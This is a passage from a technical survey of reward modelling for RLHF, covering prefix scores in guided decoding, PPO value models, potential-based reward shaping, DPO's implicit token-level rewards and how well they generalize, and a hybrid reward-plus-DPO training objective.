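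The right-hand side is the probability, in the distribution the data came from, that a response beginning with the first prefix beats one beginning with the second. If responses that start with an apology lose to those that start with an answer 70% of the time, the apology scores 0.85 lower. The proof assumes that one set of scores can reproduce all of these probabilities. This requires their log-odds to sum to zero around every loop of prefixes, the condition that Xing gives for complete responses. Because each probability is an average over many continuations, they will usually not meet this condition exactly, so the lemma is best read as an approximation.

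Even with ideal prefix scores of this kind, guided decoding doesn't reproduce the policy that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty aims for. Theorem 3 of the same paper shows that the probability of the next token is proportional to

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{RLHF},t}(y_{1:t} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{RLHF},t-1}(y_{1:t-1} \mid x)},$$

a ratio of two different policies. One is optimal for rewards on prefixes of $t$ tokens and the other for rewards on prefixes of $t-1$ tokens. They disagree about how likely the shorter prefix should be, because the longer-range policy also takes into account how well that prefix can continue. Deriving the next-token probabilities from a single optimal policy for complete responses would mean summing over every possible continuation. With 50 tokens to go and a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about $10^{235}$ of them.

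The paper compares the method, PARGS, with ARGS, which guides decoding with an ordinary reward model and always picks the top candidate. Another baseline, controlled decoding, trains a separate prefix scorer on the average reward of completions sampled from the language model. The table shows the average reward of 100 responses per task, according to a separate reward model for complete responses.

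| Method | Reddit summaries | Anthropic HH dialogue | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling without guidance | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 |
| Controlled decoding | 0.32 | −1.08 | −0.04 |
| ARGS | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
| PARGS, top candidate | 2.06 | −0.97 | 0.21 |
| PARGS, sampling | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 |
| Best of 10 | 2.2 | 0.17 | 1.15 |

The improvement over ARGS is large and highly significant for the summaries, where GPT-4 preferred the PARGS summary 73% of the time. It is just significant on UltraFeedback (p = 0.04) and not significant on the dialogue task (p = 0.46), where the fairest comparison, between the two methods that pick the top candidate, is a tie. Plain best-of-10 did far better than any guided method on two of the three tasks, and it needs only the scores of complete responses. However, it uses more computation. Its extra computation is nine times that of a single response,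 compared with 4.3 times for PARGS on the summaries and about half on the dialogue task, where the reward model was twenty times smaller than the language model.

### What should a prefix score mean?

*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with several of the same authors, identifies a flaw in inherited labels using an example with four responses. The best response and two poor ones begin with "Yes", and a mediocre one begins with "No" (the opening words are added here). The dataset contains three comparisons, in which the best response beats the mediocre one and the mediocre one beats each of the poor ones. "Yes" has then won one comparison out of three, so the reward model scores it 0.69 below "No", and guided decoding moves away from the best response.

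Rashid and colleagues find a similar problem in controlled decoding. Suppose one prefix leads to a response worth 6 or one worth −6 with equal probability, and another always leads to a response worth 4. Controlled decoding scores each prefix by the average value of its responses, which gives 0 and 4. They argue that the first prefix should score 6, the value of its best completion. Their method, FaRMA, therefore alternates the Bradley-Terry loss on complete responses with a squared penalty that pulls the score of each prefix towards the highest score among its one-token extensions.

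Taking the maximum isn't always right either, since a program that samples its tokens may not find the best completion. The equations for the optimal policy in Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), *From r to Q*, lead to a definite answer. For guided decoding to match the optimal policy under a KL penalty, the score of a prefix $s$ has to be

$$V^*(s) = \frac{1}{g} \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid s)}\big[e^{\,g\, r(x,y)}\big],$$

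with $g = 1/\beta$. This lies between the average and the maximum. In the example, the risky prefix is worth 5.3 when $g = 1$, more than the safe one, but only 1.7 when $g = 0.1$, because weak guidance leaves the program likely to end up with the bad completion. A good prefix score thus depends on the language model and on the strength of the guidance, so comparisons of complete responses can't determine it by themselves.

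The follow-up also used other language models to repeat the comparison of ARGS and PARGS. On summaries, ARGS averaged 1.46, PARGS 1.56 and FaRMA 2.05. On dialogue, they averaged 1.41, 1.63 and 1.80 respectively. With standard errors of 0.15 to 0.19, PARGS no longer has a clear advantage over an ordinary reward model on either task. FaRMA's lead on summaries is more convincing. FaRMA was also about six times faster, because its network scores every possible next token in one run.

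### Reinforcement learning uses a value model instead

PPO uses the reward model only to score the finished response. A separate value model, trained on the policy's own responses, estimates the expected final reward from each prefix. If that estimate is 0.2 before a token and 0.9 after it, the token gets credit of roughly 0.7. Theorem 1 is therefore not an objection to using a reward model this way, no matter how arbitrary the reward model's prefix scores are.

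Prefix scores can still affect training through the value model, which developers often start as a copy of the reward model, since both networks turn text into a single number. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* recommends this because it improves the first updates to the policy, and it worked in that paper for summaries of about 50 tokens.

PPO's method of assigning credit to individual tokens can fail badly on long responses, as Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) found in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics, with a program checking the final answers. The model's responses soon became much shorter, and its accuracy dropped. The program did not reward short responses, so the cause had to be in how PPO assigned credit.

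In the simplest version of PPO, the credit for a token is the final reward minus the value estimated just before it. If the reward model's scores in the summarisation example are used as values, the second token gets $0.65 - (-4.87) = 5.52$ and the end token gets $0.65 - 0.24 = 0.41$. Early tokens get a large bonus in every response, good or bad, because the reward model gives low scores to unfinished text. Yuan and colleagues measured this bias towards early tokens in their runs and attribute the shorter responses to it.

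To fix this, they train the value model before reinforcement learning starts. They freeze the policy, generate responses with it, and train the value model to predict the rewards those responses receive. They also remove the decay from the value model's training target. With a common setting, this decay shrinks the final reward by 5% for each token it travels back, leaving only 0.6% after 100 tokens. The accuracies on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination were as follows.

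| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| PPO, value model copied from the reward model | 5.6% |
| PPO with a pretrained value model | 29.4% |
| PPO with a pretrained value model and no decay in its target | 41.9% |
| GRPO | 35.8% |

*VAPO* (2025) gives the same diagnosis and adopts both changes.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in the last row, has no value model. It samples several responses to a prompt, compares each one's reward with the group's average, and gives every token in a response the same credit. In effect, it uses the expected reward given the prompt as its estimate at every position. *GRPO-λ* (2025) shows that, when the reward is 0 or 1, the resulting error is at most the probability that the policy would already have ended its response by that point, so the estimate is more reliable for early tokens. In this experiment, uniform credit was much better than credit from a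 biased value model and somewhat worse than credit from a well-trained one.

### Reward shaping

The value model makes prefix scores unnecessary for reinforcement learning. A 1999 result implies that using them as token rewards would not change the best policy anyway.

Reward shaping means giving a learner extra rewards along the way to speed up training. Arbitrary extra rewards can lead it astray. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that one kind is always safe. Choose any function $\Phi$ of the current state, called a potential, and add the change in potential at each step. For text, the state $s_t$ is the prompt and the prefix before token $t$, and without discounting the new token reward is

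$$r'_t = r_t + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t).$$

The intermediate potentials cancel over a complete response, leaving the final potential minus the potential at the prompt. If every finished response has potential 0, the total reward changes by the same amount for all responses to a prompt, and the ranking of policies stays the same. Ng and colleagues also showed that, without more knowledge of the task, no other kind of added reward is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy.

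For example, when the scores of reward models A and B from the table are split into token rewards, A's are 0, 0, 0 and 2, and B's are 0.5 each. A potential of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 after the first three tokens, and 0 at the prompt and the end, turns A's rewards into B's by adding 0.5 to each of the first three and subtracting 1.5 from the last. These potential values are B's scores for the unfinished prefixes. Since a prefix can be reached in only one way, by writing its tokens in order, any set of prefix scores works as a potential, including C's. Theorem 1 therefore leaves undecided exactly those differences in token rewards that have no effect on the optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues accordingly define two token-level rewards as equivalent if they differ only by a potential.

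In reinforcement learning, if a token receives an early bonus, the policy's later reward falls by the same amount. Guided decoding lacks this protection against undeserved bonuses. The decoding program adds the prefix score when it chooses a token but doesn't carry that score forward, so no later reduction offsets the bonus.

Rewards with the same optimal policy can differ in how quickly training finds it. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for a simple learning algorithm that keeps a table of expected rewards, shaping the reward with a potential has the same effect as adding that potential to the table's starting values. A poor potential therefore acts as a poor starting guess, which learning can take very long to correct. The proof doesn't cover PPO with neural networks, but the collapse that Yuan and colleagues observed looks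 like the same problem, because copying the reward model into the value model made the reward model's arbitrary prefix scores the starting guess.

### Which tokens earned the reward?

Because token rewards can vary freely, developers can try to choose ones that make learning easier. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide the final score among the tokens using the reward model's attention weights, which control how much each token contributes to the last hidden state. With a score of 2 and weights of 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the tokens get 0.2, 1.2, 0.4 and 0.2. They present this as potential-based shaping, although their potential depends on the final score, which a prefix doesn't determine. The optimal policy stays the same simply because the token rewards still add up to the original score.

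They compared this with the usual single reward at the end and with spreading the score evenly. The figures are rewards averaged over training, so faster learning raises them.

| Task | Single reward at the end | Spread evenly | Divided by attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Reddit summaries | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Dialogue | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

On dialogue, spreading the score evenly achieved most of the improvement, although an even spread contains no information about which tokens mattered. When the film reviews had to be 140 to 160 tokens long, training with a single reward at the end often failed, but training remained stable when the reward was spread either evenly or by attention. Part of the apparent credit-assignment problem is therefore the difficulty of learning from a late reward. The film reviews are the clearest case where attention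 helped more than even spreading.

Attention weights are never negative, so every token's reward has the same sign as the response's score. An excellent paragraph in a response with a negative score is therefore penalised too. *SCAR* (2025) argues that attention is only a rough proxy for importance and instead uses Shapley values from game theory, which credit each segment of text with its average contribution to the score over the possible orders of adding the segments. But measuring these contributions requires scoring incomplete text, which brings back the problem of unconstrained scores.

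In *S2T-RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) question whether finer credit is better. People mostly judge claims and sentences, and their labels are noisy, so dividing one uncertain score among hundreds of tokens can amplify the reward model's errors. Their method replaces one sentence at a time with alternative versions and records how the score of the complete response changes, so the reward model never scores a fragment. It uses these changes to divide the reward among sentences, then divides each sentence's share among its tokens, limiting how much any token's share can affect training. They report that training is more stable than with existing credit-assignment methods and that agreement with human preferences is about the same.

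## Reading a reward from a language model's own probabilities

A reward head produces one number per response, which a developer must divide among the tokens, but the log-probability a language model gives a response is already a sum over tokens. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to compute a reward from these log-probabilities, so that one network both writes responses and scores them.

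### From the KL penalty to an implicit reward

Their derivation starts from reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. For a single prompt $x$, the policy should maximise the average of $r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ over the responses it writes. To find the best policy, define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

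Dividing by $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving the first equation for $r(x,y)$ and substituting it into the objective gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. Its probabilities are the reference model's probabilities, each multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled to sum to 1. For example, suppose there are only two possible responses, the reference model writes each half the time, their rewards are 1 and 0, and $\beta$ is 1. The products are 1.36 and 0.5, their sum $Z$ is 1.86, and the best policy writes the first response 73% of the time.

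Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real language model, because it is a sum over every possible response. But we can use the formula in the other direction, to find the reward for which a given policy is optimal:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The first term is the implicit reward. In the example, the implicit rewards are 0.38 and −0.62 instead of 1 and 0. Both are lower by $\log Z = 0.62$, so the gap between them is still 1. An implicit reward therefore measures a response relative to the reference model's responses to the same prompt. If all the reference model's responses to a prompt were equally excellent, their implicit rewards would all be zero.

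### The DPO loss

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

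Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response by 4 and lowered that of the rejected one by 2. The policy is now about 55 times as likely as the reference model to write the chosen response and about a seventh as likely to write the rejected one. The implicit rewards are 0.4 and −0.2. Their difference is 0.6, which gives the label a probability of 0.65 and a loss of 0.437. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so every implicit reward is 0 and the loss is 0.693.

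The gradient raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of $\beta(1 - \sigma(d))$, where $d$ is the difference between the implicit rewards. When Rafailov and colleagues left out the factor $1 - \sigma(d)$, the language model could degenerate.

The loss would be the same if the two log-probabilities had fallen by 10 and 16, because the rewards would then be −1.0 and −1.6, which still differ by 0.6. DPO can therefore lower its loss while making the chosen response less likely, and in practice it often does. *From r to Q*, a 2024 follow-up by Rafailov and colleagues, explains why. Averaged over the reference model's own responses, the implicit reward equals $-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, which is negative whenever the two models differ. Developers often make the reference model by fine-tuning on the chosen responses.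 The chosen responses then resemble the reference model's own samples, so their average reward has to fall. The lost probability goes to responses outside the dataset, which nobody has compared.

DPO quickly became popular because it needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training. In the original experiments, GPT-4 preferred DPO's Reddit summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. When the same policies summarised news articles, which neither had trained on, DPO won 36% of comparisons and PPO 26%. These figures measure the quality of the text the policies write, not how well the implicit reward ranks responses they didn't write.

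### A reward for every token

Since both log-probabilities are sums over tokens, so is the implicit reward:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})}.$$

If the chosen response in the example has four tokens with log-ratios of 0.1, 3.2, 0.5 and 0.2, their rewards are 0.01, 0.32, 0.05 and 0.02, which add up to 0.4.

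The DPO loss depends only on each response's total reward, so on a single pair, many ways of dividing the totals among tokens give the same loss, just as with the prefix scores of an ordinary reward model. But implicit rewards, unlike the outputs of a reward head, are constrained because the policy's next-token probabilities must add up to one at every prefix. Raising the reward of one token therefore lowers that of others. If we knew the true reward of every complete response, only one policy would be optimal, and it would determine the reward of every token.

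Rafailov and colleagues worked out what this reward is by treating each token as a separate decision. They use a Q-function, which in reinforcement learning gives the total future reward to expect after taking an action in a given state. Here the state $s$ is the prompt and prefix, the action is the next token $v$, and the future reward includes the KL penalty. The optimal policy satisfies

$$\pi^*(v \mid s) = e^{(Q^*(s,v) - V^*(s))/\beta}, \qquad V^*(s) = \beta \log \sum_{v} e^{Q^*(s,v)/\beta}.$$

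A language model computes its next-token probabilities in the same way, by exponentiating the outputs of the language-model head and dividing by their sum. Multiplied by $\beta$, these outputs are therefore a Q-function for some reward. Combining the equations gives the implicit reward of a token, with $r(s,v)$ for the token's true reward and $s'$ for the prefix after adding it:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(v \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v \mid s)} = r(s,v) + V^*(s') - V^*(s).$$

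This is potential-based shaping with $V^*$ as the potential, which is also the prefix score that guided decoding would need to match the optimal policy. Take the earlier example, in which a risky prefix leads to a response worth 6 or −6 and a safe prefix leads to a response worth 4. Let $\beta$ be 1, and let the reference model give both options equal probability at each step. $V^*$ is then 4.85 at the prompt, 5.31 after the risky token and 4 after the safe one. The risky token has an implicit reward of 0.45 and the safe one −0.85. If the response then ends badly, the token responsible has an implicit reward of −11.31. A token's implicit reward measures how much it changes the response's prospects.

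This reading assumes that raters follow the Bradley-Terry model applied to the sum of the token rewards. It also assumes that both responses start from the same prompt and reach an end token, after which there is no further reward. Writing a token must only append it to the text, with nothing random added, which suits a single response better than a conversation in which a user replies. The reference model must give every response a nonzero probability. The trained policy must also be optimal for the true reward, which would require far more comparisons than any dataset contains.

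Every language model, even an untrained one, is optimal for *some* reward, so the Q-function reading can't show whether a particular model's rewards match what people want.

### Do the token rewards find the right tokens?

Rafailov and colleagues illustrate their theory with a summary of a Reddit post about a salary negotiation. They changed an offer of 38,000 to 250,000 and an entry-level position to a management position. In a model with 2.8 billion parameters trained with DPO, the implicit rewards singled out the wrong salary and job level, while the other tokens kept similar values. The model had trained only on comparisons of complete summaries. This result is encouraging, but the example is hand-picked, and they did not measure how often the method works.

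They also tested the theory's prediction that searching for a response that is likely under the policy is equivalent to searching for one with a high reward, with the KL penalty included. Beam search looks for likely responses by keeping several likely prefixes at each step instead of one. Using five beams raised the win rate of the summaries by 10 to 15 percentage points. With more beams, the summaries became extremely long and the win rate fell, which looks like over-optimisation of the implicit reward.

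The rewards of individual tokens may also depend on when training stops. *Se-DPO* (2026) tracked the size of these rewards during DPO training and found limited overlap between the top 20% of tokens at earlier points and the top 20% at the end. In a separate run with learned token weights, the overlap between the early and final top 20% was 33.6%, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

### Same loss, different accuracy

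A reward head and a log-ratio can express the same preferences. Rafailov and colleagues proved that for any reward, exactly one implicit reward differs from it only by a constant for each prompt, as long as the reference model gives every response a nonzero probability. If implicit rewards are less accurate in practice, the cause has to be what the model learns from limited data.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared the two directly by training three chat models on each of three preference datasets, once with a reward head and once with DPO. They tuned the training settings separately for each method. They tested every model on held-out pairs from its own dataset and on five other datasets, which covered chat, summaries and answers to questions. The table shows pairwise accuracy in percent, averaged over three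 runs.

| Model | Training data | Own dataset, implicit | Own dataset, explicit | Other datasets, implicit | Other datasets, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Chatbot Arena | 74.6 | 75.3 | 59.2 | 62.2 |
| Gemma 2B | Anthropic HH | 70.8 | 70.8 | 59.7 | 64.1 |
| Gemma 2B | UltraFeedback | 74.8 | 77.5 | 62.0 | 65.6 |
| Gemma 7B | Chatbot Arena | 81.2 | 79.1 | 64.3 | 65.3 |
| Gemma 7B | Anthropic HH | 75.3 | 71.7 | 66.3 | 68.3 |
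| Gemma 7B | UltraFeedback | 79.9 | 82.5 | 67.7 | 69.0 |
| Mistral 7B | Chatbot Arena | 81.1 | 78.8 | 62.6 | 64.6 |
| Mistral 7B | Anthropic HH | 70.7 | 72.3 | 63.2 | 68.1 |
| Mistral 7B | UltraFeedback | 81.7 | 81.6 | 66.4 | 69.2 |

Implicit and explicit rewards are about equally accurate on the datasets they were trained on, averaging 76.7% and 76.6%. On other datasets, the explicit models are ahead in all nine rows, by 2.8 points on average. Across all their tests on unfamiliar data, Lin and colleagues report that using the implicit reward lowers accuracy by 3% on average and by 7% at most. The implicit reward also did worse when they changed only the prompts, from Reddit posts to news articles, or only the model that wrote the responses.

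Implicit rewards were more accurate in some cases. With them, Gemma 2B trained on Chatbot Arena was about one point more accurate on two of the other datasets and nearly four points more accurate on RewardBench. With either of the other two training datasets, it was 6 to 7 points less accurate on RewardBench when it used implicit rewards.

A gap of three points can matter when a developer uses the scores to make new training data. Lin and colleagues had Gemma 2B write eight responses to each new prompt, used either an explicit reward model or the implicit reward to pick the best and worst, and trained the model on these pairs with DPO. After two rounds with the explicit reward model, Gemma beat GPT-4 on 13.9% of the prompts in AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following. With the implicit reward it won on 11.1%, barely above the 10.1% it scored before the first round.

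### Is generating harder than judging?

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) prove, in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, that an implicit reward model can learn to recognise correct responses without learning to write them. This rules out a natural explanation for its poor performance, which is that it has to learn both because it can only give a correct response a higher reward by making that response more likely.

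Suppose we want every correct response to score at least $\delta$ higher than every incorrect one. We can get a policy that does this by multiplying the reference model's probability of each correct response by $e^{\delta/\beta}$ and rescaling. With $\delta = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about 400. If the reference model writes a correct response once in a trillion attempts, the new policy writes one less than once in a billion attempts, even though its implicit reward separates correct from incorrect responses perfectly.

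They tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but finding one can be very hard. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on pairs in which the chosen response was a Hamiltonian cycle and the rejected one was not. On new graphs, the implicit reward ranked 99.3% of pairs correctly and the explicit reward 98.0%. When prompted to write a cycle, the implicit reward model never produced a correct one, even for graphs it had trained on.

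### How one comparison affects other responses

Razin and colleagues locate the difference in how training on one pair changes the reward of other responses. They assume that the hidden states stay fixed and only the head changes. Take a training step with learning rate $\eta$ on the pair $(x, y_w, y_l)$, and let $g = 1 - \sigma(d)$ be its gradient weight. For an explicit reward model, the reward of another response $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$ changes by

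$$\Delta r(\bar x, \bar y) = \eta g\, \big\langle h_{\bar x, \bar y},\; h_{x,y_w} - h_{x,y_l} \big\rangle.$$

The angle brackets denote an inner product, which is large when two vectors point in the same direction. The reward of $\bar y$ rises if its hidden state is more like the chosen response's than the rejected one's. The words matter only through the hidden state. Hidden states tend to capture meaning, so the reward of a paraphrase of the chosen response should rise too.

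For an implicit reward, the change is approximately

$$\Delta r(\bar x, \bar y) \approx \eta g \beta^2 \big[ S(y_w) - S(y_l) \big], \qquad S(u) = \sum_{k}\sum_{m} \rho_{k,m}(u)\, \big\langle h_{\bar x, \bar y_{<k}},\; h_{x, u_{<m}} \big\rangle,$$

where $\bar y_{<k}$ is the text of $\bar y$ before token $k$. The sum compares every position in the new response with every position in a training response $u$. For each pair of positions, it multiplies the similarity of the two contexts by the coefficient

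$$\rho_{k,m}(u) = \mathbf{1}[\bar y_k = u_m] - \pi(\bar y_k \mid x, u_{<m}) - \pi(u_m \mid \bar x, \bar y_{<k}) + \sum_{v} \pi(v \mid \bar x, \bar y_{<k})\,\pi(v \mid x, u_{<m}).$$

The first term is 1 if the two tokens are identical and 0 otherwise. For identical tokens, $\rho$ is positive, so a token of the chosen response raises the reward of other responses that use it in a similar context. For different tokens, $\rho$ can be negative, most likely when each token would have been a probable choice in the other's place, as synonyms often are. The chosen response can then lower the reward of a response that means the same thing.

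The table shows the effect of a training step on a pair in which "Yes" is chosen and "No" is rejected, for a question with four possible one-word answers. It omits the factors that are the same for every answer.

| Answer | Probability before the step | Change in implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.4 | +0.8 |
| Sure | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| No | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Nope | 0.1 | −0.2 |

"Sure" means the same as "Yes" but loses reward, because the probabilities must add up to one and "Yes" has gained more than "No" has lost. An explicit reward model would raise the score of "Sure" too, as long as the hidden state after "Sure" resembles the one after "Yes".

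### Theorem 2 and its assumptions

"Sure" and "Nope" change by the same amount in the table, so the implicit reward does not indicate which is better. Theorem 2 of Razin and colleagues generalizes this. It assumes that the hidden states stay fixed, every response is one token, and both kinds of reward model can fit the training pairs perfectly. Under these assumptions, both do fit the training pairs if the learning rate is small enough. But on pairs of tokens that never appeared as responses in training, the implicit reward's accuracy stays at exactly 50%, however long training continues and however good the hidden states are.

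This is because the language-model head has separate weights for each vocabulary entry. Training on a pair of one-token responses changes only the weights of those two tokens. All other tokens gain or lose probability by the same factor, so their implicit rewards, which start at zero, stay equal.

The explicit model does better only if the hidden states are well organised. The theorem compares it with a maximum-margin separator, the shortest weight vector that scores every chosen hidden state in the training data at least 1 higher than its rejected partner. After enough training, the explicit model correctly ranks every new pair that this separator ranks correctly. If the hidden state after "Sure" is far from the one after "Yes", this guarantee may not help.

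These conditions are narrow. Real responses have hundreds of tokens, nearly all of which also occur somewhere in the training data, and ordinary training changes the hidden states too. Without the assumption of fixed hidden states, both formulas gain extra terms that depend on the network and are hard to interpret. The evidence against implicit rewards is therefore mostly experimental.

### Paraphrases and new subjects

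In one experiment, Razin and colleagues used prompts from Persona, a dataset that asks a model whether it agrees with various statements. They wrote four chosen responses that express agreement and four rejected ones that express disagreement. They then trained four language models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on these responses as both explicit and implicit reward models, this time letting the hidden states change. Both kinds ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models still had an accuracy of 1, while the implicit models had an accuracy of 0.022 on training prompts and 0.019 on new ones.

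An accuracy of 0.02 is far below chance, so the implicit rewards ranked the wrong paraphrase higher almost every time. Theorem 2 predicts only a tie, but the formula for the change in reward allows a reversal. However, the same eight responses were repeated across all the prompts, which made their exact words unusually easy to memorise. Preference datasets are much more varied, and the results on them are less extreme.

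For a more realistic test, they trained six chat models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback or on RewardMATH, a set of correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems. To test the models on different wording with the same meaning, they had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the UltraFeedback test responses or translate them into French or Spanish, and they used RewardBench's mathematics pairs for the models trained on RewardMATH. They also tested the models on subjects not covered in their training, using mathematics and code for those trained on UltraFeedback and chat and code for those trained on RewardMATH.

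| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Different wording | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Different subject | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Different wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Different subject | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit models scored higher than the implicit models on both tests with different wording. After training on UltraFeedback, however, changing the wording lowered the explicit models' scores by nearly 9 points and the implicit models' by only about 4, so the gap narrowed. Razin and colleagues argue that the ordinary test set already contains familiar meanings in new words, which would explain why the implicit models were so far behind there. The result for RewardMATH is much clearer. But Wu and colleagues found that RewardBench's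 correct and incorrect solutions also differ in format, so some of the explicit models' 98.8% may come from formatting.

On new subjects, implicit rewards did as well as explicit ones or better. After training on UltraFeedback, they led by ten points on mathematics and code and trailed by the same amount on UltraFeedback itself. Razin and colleagues leave the cause of the lead open, and it may not be reliable. When Lin and colleagues trained Gemma 2B on UltraFeedback, the implicit reward scored 71.7% on the reasoning part of RewardBench, which also consists of mathematics and code, compared with 83.0% for the explicit reward. Their implicit models were also much closer to the explicit ones on UltraFeedback itself. The size of the gap, and sometimes its direction, evidently depends on the language model and the training settings.

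Razin and colleagues ruled out two other explanations. Implicit rewards use the hidden states at every token, including some from before the meaning of the response is clear. But explicit models trained on all these hidden states didn't show the same weakness. Removing the reference model from the implicit reward didn't close the gap either. They also tested reward models that read a response and are then asked whether it is good, with the probability of "Yes" as the reward. These behaved like explicit models, although they use the language-model head, as implicit models do. The weakness therefore seems to come from scoring a response by the probabilities of its own tokens.

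Explicit models also produced a larger average gap between the rewards of the two responses in a pair, by about 25% on the UltraFeedback test set (1.01 against 0.81, with all rewards on a common scale). Larger gaps mean a higher reward variance, which should make reinforcement learning faster.

### Later evidence

Newer tests still favour explicit rewards. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) introduces a benchmark in which each prompt calls for a particular style, such as a precise legal definition or an informal explanation for teenagers. The reward model has to prefer the response written in that style over three others. Zhou and Li tested two released models from the Tulu 3 family, both based on Llama 3.1 8B. The one with a reward head ranked 62.7% of pairs correctly and picked the right response out of four 39.3% of the time. The DPO model's implicit reward scored 55.4% and 31.1%, not far above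 the 50% and 25% expected from guessing. The DPO model was intended as a chatbot, so the two models' training may have differed in more than the kind of reward.

The content of the responses also matters. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization*, trained ten language models to translate questions into database queries. DPO made six of the models worse when the responses were bare queries, but improved all ten when the responses also contained step-by-step reasoning. With reasoning included, the implicit reward also distinguished correct responses from incorrect ones more accurately. For one 7-billion-parameter model, DPO's accuracy gain rose from 0.2 to 4.5 percentage points.

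In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) accept that implicit rewards are fragile. They attribute this to the training target rather than the log-ratio itself, because the target constrains only the total for a complete response. They trained the log-ratio to predict, at every prefix, whether a mathematical solution would end correctly. On a test of finding errors in such solutions, a 0.6-billion-parameter model trained this way had an F1 score of 39.1, compared with 27.8 with DPO.

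## Adding a preference loss on token probabilities

DPO trains a language-model head on preference pairs, and standard reward modelling trains a reward head on the same kind of pairs. In *HAF-RM*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2024) proposed a hybrid objective that trains both heads together on one network. The reward head still produces the score, and the DPO loss is used only to shape the layers the heads share. They argue that a reward model has to learn both an internal representation of what people prefer and a mapping from that representation to a number, and that a single sequence-level loss gives the representation too little supervision.

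### One network, two losses

Liu and colleagues keep the language-model head that developers usually remove, and add the reward head next to it. The loss for one preference pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{H} = -\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the policy loss. They use $\alpha = 0.2$ and set DPO's $\beta$ to 0.1.

In the earlier examples, a reward head that scored two responses 1.2 and 0.4 had a Bradley-Terry loss of 0.371, and a policy with implicit rewards of 0.4 and −0.2 had a DPO loss of 0.437. If both heads belong to one network, the hybrid loss is $0.371 + 0.2 \times 0.437 = 0.459$. Before training, when each head gives both responses the same reward, it is $0.693 + 0.2 \times 0.693 = 0.832$.

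The Bradley-Terry term updates the reward head, the DPO term updates the language-model head, and both update the shared layers, which hold nearly all the weights. The reference model stays frozen, so a developer can compute its log-probabilities for the two responses once, before training starts. After training, scoring doesn't require the language-model head, so the finished reward model takes no more compute to run than an ordinary one.

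### How much of this is token-level?

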